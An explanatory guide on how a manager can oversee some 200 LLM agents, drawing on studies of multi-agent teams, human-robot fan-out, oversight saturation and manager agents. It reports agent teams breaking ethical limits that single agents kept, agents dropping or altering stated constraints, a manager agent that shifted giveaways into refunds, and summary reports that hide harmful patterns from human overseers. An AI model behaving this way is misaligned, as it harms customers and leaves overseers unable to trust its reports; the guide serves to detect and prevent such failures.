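They tested whether organising the agents differently would help. They generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and varied the structure (hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random), the mix of roles, the lines of communication and the proportion of agents told to ignore ethics. A larger share of ordinary agents raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. Hierarchies and hub-and-spoke structures slightly lowered both. The consultancies with the best combinations of the two scores consisted entirely of ordinary agents or entirely of agents told to ignore ethics. The agents' instructions therefore mattered more than who reported to whom. In the software tasks, a single agent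 scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85, so dividing the work between just two agents was enough to lower the score.

The paper's introduction also claims that simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap. But neither the main text nor the appendices report those experiments, and the conclusion leaves remedies to future work, so the claim is not an established result. The transcripts show that review failed when busy colleagues approved each other's tickets. They don't show how a separate check against the original goal would perform.

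### How much of this applies to a manager's fleet

The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, three months after Opus 4.1. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
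| Sepsis treatment | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis treatment | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | Business | +0.087 | No significant change |
| News recommendation | Ethics | −0.142 | No significant change |

With the newer model, the ethics gap nearly closed in two of the three settings. In the news task, both the single agent and the team behaved better than before, but the gap between them remained. The average gap in the consultancy was small, but teams running Opus 4.5 still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in the tasks about an election campaign and a car plant.

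Results for other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send or format its emails correctly, which hampered its teams. Neither showed the general gap. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results don't predict what a team would do today, but they show that good behaviour by a single agent doesn't necessarily carry over to a team running the same model.

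The study measured business goals and conduct, not whether the work served an organisation's strategy, so applying its result to strategy is an extrapolation. The problem is probably worse for strategy. In the consultancy tasks, nobody wrote down the ethical limits for the agents, but a single agent mostly kept to limits it had learned in training. The accounting company's refusal to build features for single customers isn't a moral principle, and no developer has trained a model to follow it, so an agent that isn't told about it can't rely on its training instead.

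A manager should also be cautious about good results, because the teams did better on the stated goal but worse on the limits. The number a manager is most likely to watch would have improved. If the accounting company divided its renewals work and the renewal rate rose from 92% to 94%, the change would look like a success. The manager would have to check separately for promises about next year's prices, because such promises help persuade customers to renew.

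The results also weaken the case for dividing work at all. With Opus 4.5, the team's ethical disadvantage shrank, but so did its business advantage, which almost disappeared in the sepsis task. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that one agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider first whether a fixed sequence of steps, some done by language models, would be enough without autonomous agents. The accounting company could prepare its quotes this way, with a program calculating the discount and a model only writing the message.

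A manager can settle the question for a particular job by trying both arrangements. The company could take 40 of last year's renewals and have one agent prepare each case in full, then have a team prepare the same 40. If the team finishes in a third of the time but breaks a limit in six cases, compared with one for the single agent, the manager can weigh the time saved against the five additional cases with a broken limit. Counting broken limits separately is important because the team's speed would offset them in a single overall grade.

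### What studies of failed teams have found

Researchers have been classifying the failures of multi-agent systems since at least 2025, when Cemri and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They examined more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* summarises the groups as follows:

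- Faults in the system's design, including ambiguous specifications, unclear roles and missing constraints. The accounting company's missing ban on price promises belongs here, as does the job of telling customers about fixes.
- Misalignment between agents, including poor communication, conflicting objectives and different versions of the facts. The removal of the bank format is an example.
- Gaps in verification, where nothing adequately checks the output.

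A language model did the labelling, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it agreed well with human experts. Reid and colleagues report that roughly one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable members fail in a badly designed organisation. The results for Opus 4.5 qualify that conclusion but do not refute it, since a better model closed most of the gap in two settings and none of it in the third.

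A newer study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), examines why teams of agents fail to recover from their mistakes. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in which several agents debated a question over multiple rounds, then analysed 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. Failures to correct an error appeared in 94.9% of them, and faulty agreement, such as settling on an answer too early, in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it.

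Their comparison with 500 successful debates tells a manager more. A model labelled the errors without knowing how each debate had ended.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure of coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persistence with a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

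The agents made ordinary mistakes about as often when they succeeded as when they failed, but the groups that succeeded were more likely to correct them. Many group failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

Pitre and colleagues then changed one feature of the teams at a time. Letting agents look up source documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often overrode a member who had the right answer. Adding a hierarchy made the answers more stable but no more accurate, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

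The last result appears to contradict Reid and colleagues, who recommend specifying each agent's role at every stage. But agents in a debate all answer the same question, so a role only changes their point of view, whereas in divided work it determines who does what. No agent told customers about fixes because no role included that job. The debates also used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, some of them small. The findings on roles and hierarchy are therefore weak evidence about a team of stronger agents with separate jobs. The benefit of evidence seems more likely to carry over, since any agent checking a colleague's work needs something to check it against.

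### Checking the division before the work starts

An error in the plan affects all the work that follows. Reid and colleagues describe Barrak's study of a chain of three agents, in which the first planned the work, the second carried it out and the third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

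For important jobs, the manager should review the list of sub-tasks before any agent begins. The October renewals have only three, so this takes a few minutes. For each limit in the strategy statement, the manager asks which sub-tasks could break it. The ban on promising future prices applies to the pricing sub-task and even more to the message sub-task, and the manager can see that the message sub-task doesn't mention it. The manager also asks which sub-task achieves each goal. If none does, no agent is responsible for that goal, and if two do, there needs to be a rule about who decides.

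This check catches only problems the manager can foresee. Someone reading "reduce maintenance" in one plan and "keep mid-sized customers" in another might not think of a format for bank statements. The choices that follow deal with conflicts and omissions found during the work.

### Repeating the limits in every sub-task

The company's software should attach the whole strategy statement, word for word, to each sub-task. If a manager agent instead picks out the relevant limits or restates them, it can omit one, as with the October messages, or change one, as when 5% became 20% in the news team's documentation. Having the whole statement also lets an agent notice when its own sub-task conflicts with the overall strategy.

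Nobody has yet shown how much this helps a divided team, and the support for it is indirect. Stating the limits made breaches much rarer in Voroshilov's simulation, but that involved a single agent. In the news task, the project manager agent had the 5% figure and the ranking code still didn't apply it, which shows the weakness of stating a limit only at the top.

Repeating the statement has drawbacks. It has to stay short, because agents follow long lists of rules poorly, and an agent that knows a limit may reveal it. A support agent doesn't need to quote prices, but if its instructions mention a maximum discount of 15%, a customer may get that figure out of it. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several parties, despite explicit instructions on privacy. The accounting company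 can have a program block any support message that mentions a discount, which is safer than relying on the agent's discretion and lets the agent keep the full statement.

### Structured handoffs

Agents often pass work to each other in ordinary sentences, which makes omissions hard to notice. In a structured handoff, the sender fills in a fixed form that software can check for missing or impossible entries.

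Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in an accurate sentence that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent stops at the two empty fields and has the chatbot ask the contractor for the missing details.

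For the accounting company, a ticket from support to the coding agents could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | New feature | The coding agent applies the wrong rule; a fault needs fixing even if it affects one customer |
| Customers who need it | Three account numbers | A feature for a single customer |
| Customers who would lose something | 25 mid-sized customers who use the old format | A change that puts renewals at risk |
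| Applicable strategy statement | Version 4, attached in full | A missing or outdated limit |
| Who tells the customer | The support agent that opened the case | Work that belongs to nobody |
| What the sender doesn't know | Whether the customer would accept a different format | A guess by the receiving agent |

If a ticket has an empty field, the software returns it to its sender. It also keeps the support case open until the named agent has told the customer. The 90 customers whose faults were repaired would then have heard from the company.

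Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures a company can take. They report that GitHub's engineers also blame such failures more on a lack of structure than on weak models. The travel case is an illustration and doesn't measure how many failures a form would prevent. A form can also contain false information. An agent that has to name three customers may name three who would merely tolerate the feature. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to give the number of the support case in which each customer asked for the feature, and having a program confirm that the case exists.

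A form works well for a quote, which has a few known parts, but a customer's reasons for considering a competitor may not fit any field. When they don't, the support agent can attach the conversation itself, so the renewals agent doesn't depend on a summary. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording what the receiving agent took the message to mean, which later helps someone find where a wrong assumption began.

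### Keeping conflicting goals with one agent

When two goals compete for the same decision, the simplest arrangement is to give both to one agent. The single agent in the news task did this with a formula:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

Suppose a sensational article has an engagement score of 100 and a risk of 0.9. The formula lowers its score to 100 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 37. A sober article with an engagement score of 60 and no risk keeps its 60 and ranks higher. The formula wasn't strict enough to meet the 5% limit, but someone reading it can see how the agent traded one goal against the other and can raise the 0.7. In the team's version, no single agent had made that trade-off.

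The accounting company can do the same with maintenance by requiring a coding agent to find out which customers use something, and what their contracts are worth, before proposing to remove it. The agent would then have compared the $30,000 saving with the $500,000 of contracts, and either kept the format or referred the question to the manager.

An agent given both goals can still neglect one. In the sepsis task, single agents running Opus 4.5 mostly used a simple prompt that defaulted to treating every patient, which protected patients but cost far more than the budget allowed. The teams tried more varied methods, which lowered the cost but missed more cases. An agent with both goals still needs the ranking in the strategy statement to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

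If a company gave all goals that might conflict to the same agent, it would be back to one agent doing everything. It makes sense to combine goals when a single decision affects both and is hard to undo, such as removing a feature. When goals conflict only through the total of many agents' decisions, such as the discounts offered by forty renewals agents, no one agent can resolve the conflict, so the company needs a limit on the total.

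### Checking the final product against the original goal

The last safeguard is to compare the finished work with what the organisation originally asked for. Reid and colleagues call the absence of this check a task verification gap, in which each agent confirms that it did its own piece but nobody examines the whole. The comparison has to use the text of the original request. A checker relying on the news team's documentation would have accepted 20% misinformation as the target, and one relying on the accounting company's closed tickets would have counted 90 satisfied customers.

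A good checker has no sub-task in the job and receives the original goal, the finished product and access to the underlying records. The reviewers in the software team, by contrast, had tickets of their own and looked at one change at a time. If the checker is an agent, running it on a different model from the other agents reduces the risk that it shares their mistakes. The checker should also reach its own conclusion before seeing the team's, since many of the failures that Pitre and colleagues studied began when agents saw each other's answers.

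For the October renewals, the company would hold all 200 quotes and messages until the check is complete. A program adds up the discounts, which should come to about $400,000, or 10% of $4 million. A checking agent then searches the messages for anything a customer could read as a promise. Suppose it flags 42 messages, the 30 that contain promises and 12 false alarms. A person can read them in 84 minutes, at two minutes each, and the writing agent can then correct the 30 before any customer sees them.

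The company can hold the renewals because they form a batch with a deadline. Support replies have to go out immediately, so the company can check them as a whole only afterwards. For the repaired faults, someone can compare the list of fixes with the messages customers later received. Any fix without a matching message is unfinished work.

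## How many agents one person can oversee, and when to add a manager agent

Every check described so far takes some of the manager's time. A manager who works 40 hours a week and oversees 200 agents has 12 minutes a week for each, if the manager does nothing else. Whether that is enough depends on how long an agent can work without attention. Robotics researchers developed a way to estimate this when they wanted one person to operate several robots.

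### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is, in its simplest form, the time each intervention takes. The estimate is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

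If an agent can work alone for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the manager's attention, the fan-out is (25 + 5) / 5, or 6. While the manager deals with one agent, the other five are working.

The accounting company's manager has 200 agents. If each intervention takes five minutes, each agent would have to work unattended for 995 minutes, or about two working days, between interventions. A support agent handles about 100 cases in that time.

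Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and telling it. They expect understanding the situation to limit fan-out most, because the person has to do it again at every switch. Choosing a robot also takes longer as the number of robots grows. If these two parts add three minutes to each five-minute intervention, the estimate falls from 6 to (25 + 8) / 8, or about 4.

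*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing hundreds of agents as a problem of deciding which ones to scrutinize. Software can make that choice, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor rule may be worse than checking the robots in turn. Their example is a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement, which in a windstorm means waving trees. A rule that sent the accounting company's manager to the angriest customers would have a similar fault, because it would never show the manager the calm customers who were getting 15% off.

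### Why the real number is lower

At a fan-out of six, the manager is busy every minute, which works only if the agents need attention in perfect rotation. In practice, two will often need it at once. If the 25 and 5 minutes are averages and the actual times vary randomly, a standard queueing calculation gives an average of about four agents working instead of five. An agent that needs attention waits about seven minutes for it. Adding a seventh agent raises the average number working by less than 0.4.

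Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a model of one person supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness, where a drone waited because the operator hadn't noticed it needed help. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. An estimate of six would fall to about two with the 67% reduction, and to just under four with the 36% reduction.

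The manager may also misjudge how long an agent can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can operate by itself from how long its operator believes it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed, and the paper's theory predicts a larger overestimate as the difference between the two times grows. If an agent can work for 25 minutes but the manager checks it after 10, the estimated number of agents the manager can oversee drops from 6 to 3. A manager who waits 40 minutes spends less time checking but leaves the agent stuck, or making mistakes, for 15 minutes.

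These studies concern robots and drones, so the percentages may not apply to language-model agents, but the causes probably do because they come from how people divide their attention.

### What fan-out leaves out

Fan-out measures the attention that agents need to keep working, not the attention needed to check that their work serves the strategy. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Its current progress looks good, so nothing prompts the operator to intervene.

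The renewals agents were in that position. They had a clear rule, rarely got stuck and could have run for months without help. A long neglect time gives a high fan-out, so the formula would have implied that the manager could oversee many more of them, even though the average discount was 13%. The fan-out models also have no term for looking at several agents together. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, criticises older models for assuming that the person always deals with one robot at a time.

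The manager can apply the idea of neglect time to the whole fleet by asking how long a total can go unchecked before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the manager checks the average discount every Friday, an excess of $1.5 million a year costs about $29,000 before the manager sees it. With a quarterly check, it costs $375,000.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to how much work there is to review. There are three times as many support agents as renewals agents, but they handle about 600 times as many items. At $20,000 a contract, the 40 renewals agents produce about 50 quotes a week, which a person could read in two and a half hours at three minutes each. The 120 support agents handle 30,000 cases in a five-day week, which would take 1,500 hours to read at the same speed.

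### Which questions should reach the manager

Agents can ask the manager fewer questions by looking for missing information themselves. But searching takes time and may fail, in which case the manager gets the question later. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search the records, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

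Suppose a renewals agent needs to know how many employees a customer has, and there is a 60% chance that the figure is in the records. If it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it, so the first search has a 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, chance of succeeding. Each failed search makes it less likely that the figure is there, so the chance of success on the next search falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

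An agent with other work to do can be better off asking a question sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works and it can withdraw the question if it finds the information first. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each agent's question separately always gives the best order for answering, because the best order depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

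A batch of four tasks is much smaller than the workload of a fleet of 200 agents. The model also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but people make mistakes when they have to answer too many questions.

### How people oversee agents now

Few people yet run many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) measured the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the week before 11 June 2026. Among users outside OpenAI, 67.4% never had two agents working at the same time, and most of the rest never had more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more working at once at some point. These figures don't measure supervision, so people running five agents may have supervised them very little.

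People also tend to supervise agents in regular business use closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

Supervising AI can be tiring. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers and published the results in the *Harvard Business Review*. Fortune (2026) reports that respondents who used up to three AI tools felt more productive, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users had experienced mental fatigue the researchers call "brain fry". People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

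A manager can't use the survey to decide how many agents to run. The productivity figures are the workers' own impressions, and people with four tools may have had heavier or more fragmented jobs to begin with. The survey also counted tools rather than agents, so all 200 of the accounting company's agents could count as one tool if they ran on a single platform.

Interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 give a better idea of what people do when they can't check everything (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Several found correcting an agent partway through unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

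Review was the hardest part. The developers knew the code less well than if they had written it, and each time an agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else. They relied on four shortcuts, each of which would have missed something at the accounting company.

| Developers' shortcut | What it could miss at the accounting company |
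|---|---|
| Take the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work | A plan to "add an approval step" that doesn't mention that only one customer wants it |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The 45 single-customer features, all of which passed |
| Skim the output, the agent's explanation or a summary of changes | A promise about next year's price near the end of a long message |
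| Trust the agent on an unfamiliar subject | A change to tax calculations that the manager isn't qualified to judge |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything that agents produce. That is fair, but all four shortcuts test whether work looks right, and none compares it with what the organisation wants. One developer also ran the same prompt on two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

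Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who delegate longer jobs may need to watch their agents more closely. The interviews also don't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. In a controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

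### Detecting oversight saturation

Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more than their human reviewers can examine carefully. Reid and colleagues describe how it develops. Reviewers come to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. All this can happen long before a serious error gets through, so the absence of incidents doesn't show that oversight is working.

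*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents inherently erodes the overseer's skill. It draws on the "irony of automation" that psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people who use chatbots, but it gives managers a reason to measure their reviewers' performance as well as their agents'.

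Reid and colleagues recommend tracking several signs of overload, four of which are easy to collect:

- Queue age, or how long items wait for review. A rising age means that work is arriving faster than people can review it.
- Time per review. If it falls as the volume rises, reviewers are probably skimming.
- Override rate, the share of items on which the reviewer changes or rejects the agent's decision. A fall could mean that the agents have improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking.
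- The catch rate for seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the review queue. This is the most direct of the four, because whoever planted the mistakes knows the right answers.

Suppose the accounting company's manager sets aside eight hours a week for cases that agents refer. The table compares a week in March with a week in June. The first four rows exclude the seeded errors.

| Sign | March | June |
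|---|---|---|
| Referred cases per week | 96 | 240 |
| Age of the oldest case | 1 day | 1 day |
| Average time per review | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cases overridden | 8 (8.3%) | 7 (2.9%) |
| Seeded errors caught that month | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The queue looks equally healthy in both months because the manager kept up by spending less time on each case. The seeded errors suggest that the agents got worse, though the override rate alone could make it look as if they had improved. In March, the manager caught 90% of the seeded errors, so the 8 overrides imply about 9 real errors. In June, the manager caught only 45%, so the 7 overrides imply about 16 real errors, of which about 9 got through. Twenty seeded errors give only a rough catch rate, and the estimates assume that real errors are about as hard to spot as seeded ones.

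A quote with 14% off, justified only by a complaint, is therefore a better error to seed than a quote with 40% off. The 14% quote is within the limit and reads well, but the strategy statement forbids it. The 40% quote is easy to catch, and a program should already have blocked it. The company's software must remove each seeded error after the review so that it never reaches a customer.

Reid and colleagues also suggest re-examining past cases with ample time and comparing the new judgements with the reviewers' original ones, made under normal load. This doesn't require anyone to invent mistakes, but it takes longer, and the second judgement can be wrong too.

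Reid and colleagues say that the organisation must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers when reviewers have more work than they can handle. At five minutes a case, the accounting company's manager can review 96 cases in eight hours. The software should enforce that limit, because a manager with a growing queue will be tempted to read faster. The company can also stop sending reviewers low-risk, reversible decisions, such as resending an invoice, so that they have more time for the others. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse its work, because reviewing cases achieves little if they can't act on the problems they find.

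A better agent may reduce the review load more than a faster reviewer would. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test, READY, in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 6,000 support cases a day, the second system would need 576 fewer reviews. The company should compare models by how much review they need as well as by how often they are right.

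### The case for a manager agent

If support agents refer 1% of their cases, the manager receives 300 a week, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The manager's eight hours have to cover every group, so perhaps six can go to support, enough for 72 cases. The company could hire someone to handle the other 228, which would take 19 hours, about half a full-time job. Or it could add a manager agent to settle those 228 and pass the other 72 to the manager.

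A manager agent is cheap, doesn't tire and can read every case in full. It also suits this work fairly well, because most of the 228 questions will concern things the company has already decided, such as whether a refund rule covers a late cancellation. A person can check the answers against the written policy. The renewals agents don't need a manager agent, because a person can read their 50 weekly quotes and a program can add up the discounts.

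Research on manager agents is still limited. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which a manager agent breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to human and AI workers, and follows their progress. They tested manager agents running GPT-5 on 20 workflows, and the agents struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly at the same time. Newer models may do better, but a manager agent at the accounting company would also have to close cases, follow the policy and avoid keeping customers waiting, all at once.

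*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a real but very small business, an office shop run by an agent called Claudius, which had given staff too many discounts and lost money. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to manage Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue just as discounts did.

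The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have been despite the chief executive. It gave more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic made several changes at once in a single shop, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the refunds suggest checking other numbers when a manager agent improves the one it was meant to control.

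The same thing could easily happen at the accounting company. Its manager agent is not allowed to answer a complaint with a price cut, so it might start offering a free month of service instead. On a $20,000 contract, that is worth $1,667. Six such offers a week would cost about $520,000 a year, equivalent to raising the average discount by more than a percentage point, but none of it would appear in the discount total.

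A manager agent can also fail in the same ways as the agents below it, especially if they run on the same model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The company also shouldn't expect an extra layer to improve judgement by itself, since hierarchies didn't help in Shen and colleagues' consultancies.

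These results support a narrow use of manager agents. The company should first remove unnecessary referrals and have a program do the simple checks. If too many cases remain, a manager agent can settle those with a written answer, as long as someone can reverse its decisions. Even in busy weeks, a person should still decide the cases that the strategy statement reserves for the manager.

### What the manager no longer sees

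Suppose the company had put a manager agent over renewals after all. Its weekly report might have stated that 50 quotes were sent, that all were within the 15% limit, and that every discount had a recorded reason. All three statements would have been true, but 40 of the quotes were for 15% off and ten were for 5%, so the average discount was 13%. A person who read the quotes one after another would have noticed how often the 15% discount came up. The report would have shown only that each quote was permitted, so the manager would have missed the pattern and the chance to ask whether it served the strategy.

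Reasons and doubts also get lost as agents summarize each other's work. A customer tells a support agent, "We'll probably leave in March because you removed our bank format." The support agent records a complaint about a missing feature and notes that the customer may leave. The manager agent explains how to convert the file and marks the case as settled. The weekly report counts it among 228 settled cases. Nobody has written anything false, but the report leaves out the date, the reason and the risk to a $20,000 contract.

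The human manager also stops seeing the cases that the manager agent doesn't pass on. If the agent wrongly settles 5% of those 228 cases, it makes about 11 bad decisions a week, and a reviewer who reads only the 72 referrals won't find them.

The company can limit these losses with a few arrangements:

- A program calculates the totals directly from the company's records, so that they don't depend on what the manager agent chooses to report.
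- Software picks some settled cases at random for the human manager to read in full.
- Support agents send the cases named in the strategy statement straight to the human manager.
- The company places seeded errors among the cases that go to the manager agent too, and measures its catch rate separately.
- Stopping the manager agent also stops any agents it has started. Reid and colleagues warn that they may otherwise keep running with nobody in charge of them.

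Reid and colleagues propose another useful test, in which a reviewer takes a finished piece of work and reconstructs what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The company can measure how accurate the account is and how long it takes. If the manager needs an hour to explain one settled support case, the layer has made the work too hard to follow, even if the decision was right.

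### A 40-hour week for 200 agents

With a manager agent over support, the human manager's week might look like this:

| Work | What it involves | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Support (120 agents) | 72 referred cases at 5 minutes; 40 randomly chosen cases at 3 minutes | 8 |
| Renewals (40 agents) | All 50 quotes at 3 minutes; 18 referred cases at 5 minutes | 4 |
| Coding (30 agents) | 6 tickets for new features at 15 minutes; 6 referred cases at 5 minutes | 2 |
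| Marketing (10 agents) | 20 pieces at 3 minutes | 1 |
| Checking the oversight | 5 new seeded errors at 12 minutes; 40 cases settled by the manager agent at 3 minutes | 3 |
| Work done by hand | 6 renewals priced at 20 minutes each; 12 support cases answered at 5 minutes each | 3 |
| The whole | Comparing the combined results with the strategy statement and deciding what to change | 8 |
| Colleagues | Meetings and questions from the rest of the company | 5 |
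| Reserve | Anything unexpected | 6 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

The hours depend on the amount of work and what is at stake, so renewals get six minutes per agent and support gets four. The 96 referred cases take eight hours total, the limit the software enforces.

The work done by hand preserves the manager's own judgement, which is why Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people. The manager should price the six renewals before seeing the agents' quotes, because people tend to agree with a machine's answer when they see it first, as Mitchell and colleagues note. If the manager's prices average 8% off and the agents' average 13%, the gap is worth investigating, though six contracts are too few to prove much.

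The manager spends the eight hours set aside for the combined work reviewing it across the groups, and might then notice the link between complaints and discounts. No study has established how many hours this review takes, so eight is a starting point. The manager should increase it if problems in the totals keep being found late.

The hours for checking the combined work are also the easiest to lose, because no agent is waiting for them. If referred cases doubled to 192, they would take another eight hours. The reserve would cover six, and pausing new features and marketing for the week would free another two and a half. The manager could then handle the extra cases and still spend eight hours on that check.

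## Setting limits for each agent and for the total

A program can enforce a limit on every quote without using any of the manager's 40 hours. But the accounting company's 15% limit on single quotes guarantees only that the average won't exceed 15%. If the agents discounted every quote by 15%, discounts would total $7.5 million a year, $2.5 million more than the company intends.

A tolerance that is safe for one agent can be unsafe for forty. Each renewals agent quotes on about $1.25 million of contracts a year, so an agent that discounts two points too much costs the company $25,000. A manager might accept that, especially if another agent discounts two points too little. If all forty discount two points too much, the cost is $1 million. The tolerance the company can afford therefore depends on whether the agents' errors cancel out.

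### When errors cancel

Suppose the right discount is 10% for every customer and each of n agents makes one quote. An agent's error is its quote minus 10%. The errors have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. When r is 0, one agent's error gives no information about another's, and when r is 1, all the agents make the same error.

The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, so

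variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent errors, the variance would be s²/n. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the actual one:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The table applies both formulas to the forty renewals agents, with s set to 4 percentage points. The last column assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

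| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the average | Effective number of agents | Chance that the average is more than 2 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 points | 40 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.40 points | 8.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.86 points | 2.0 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 3.80 points | 1.1 | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of having forty agents, because there are 1,560 covariances and only 40 variances.

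*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) explains the correlation by splitting each agent's error into a part common to all the agents and a part specific to that agent. At a correlation r of 0.5, each part accounts for half of the variance of 16, or 8. Averaging forty agents shrinks the specific part to 8/40, or 0.2, but the common part stays at 8. Adding more agents can't reduce the variance below 8, so the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2.

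*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the formula also works for answers that are either right or wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, then p(1 − p) replaces s². If each of the 120 support agents has a 90% chance of answering a new tax question correctly and their errors are independent, the share answering correctly has a standard deviation of 2.7 points around 90%. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 21 points, so on some questions a large part of the fleet gives customers the same wrong answer.

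### A lean that every agent shares

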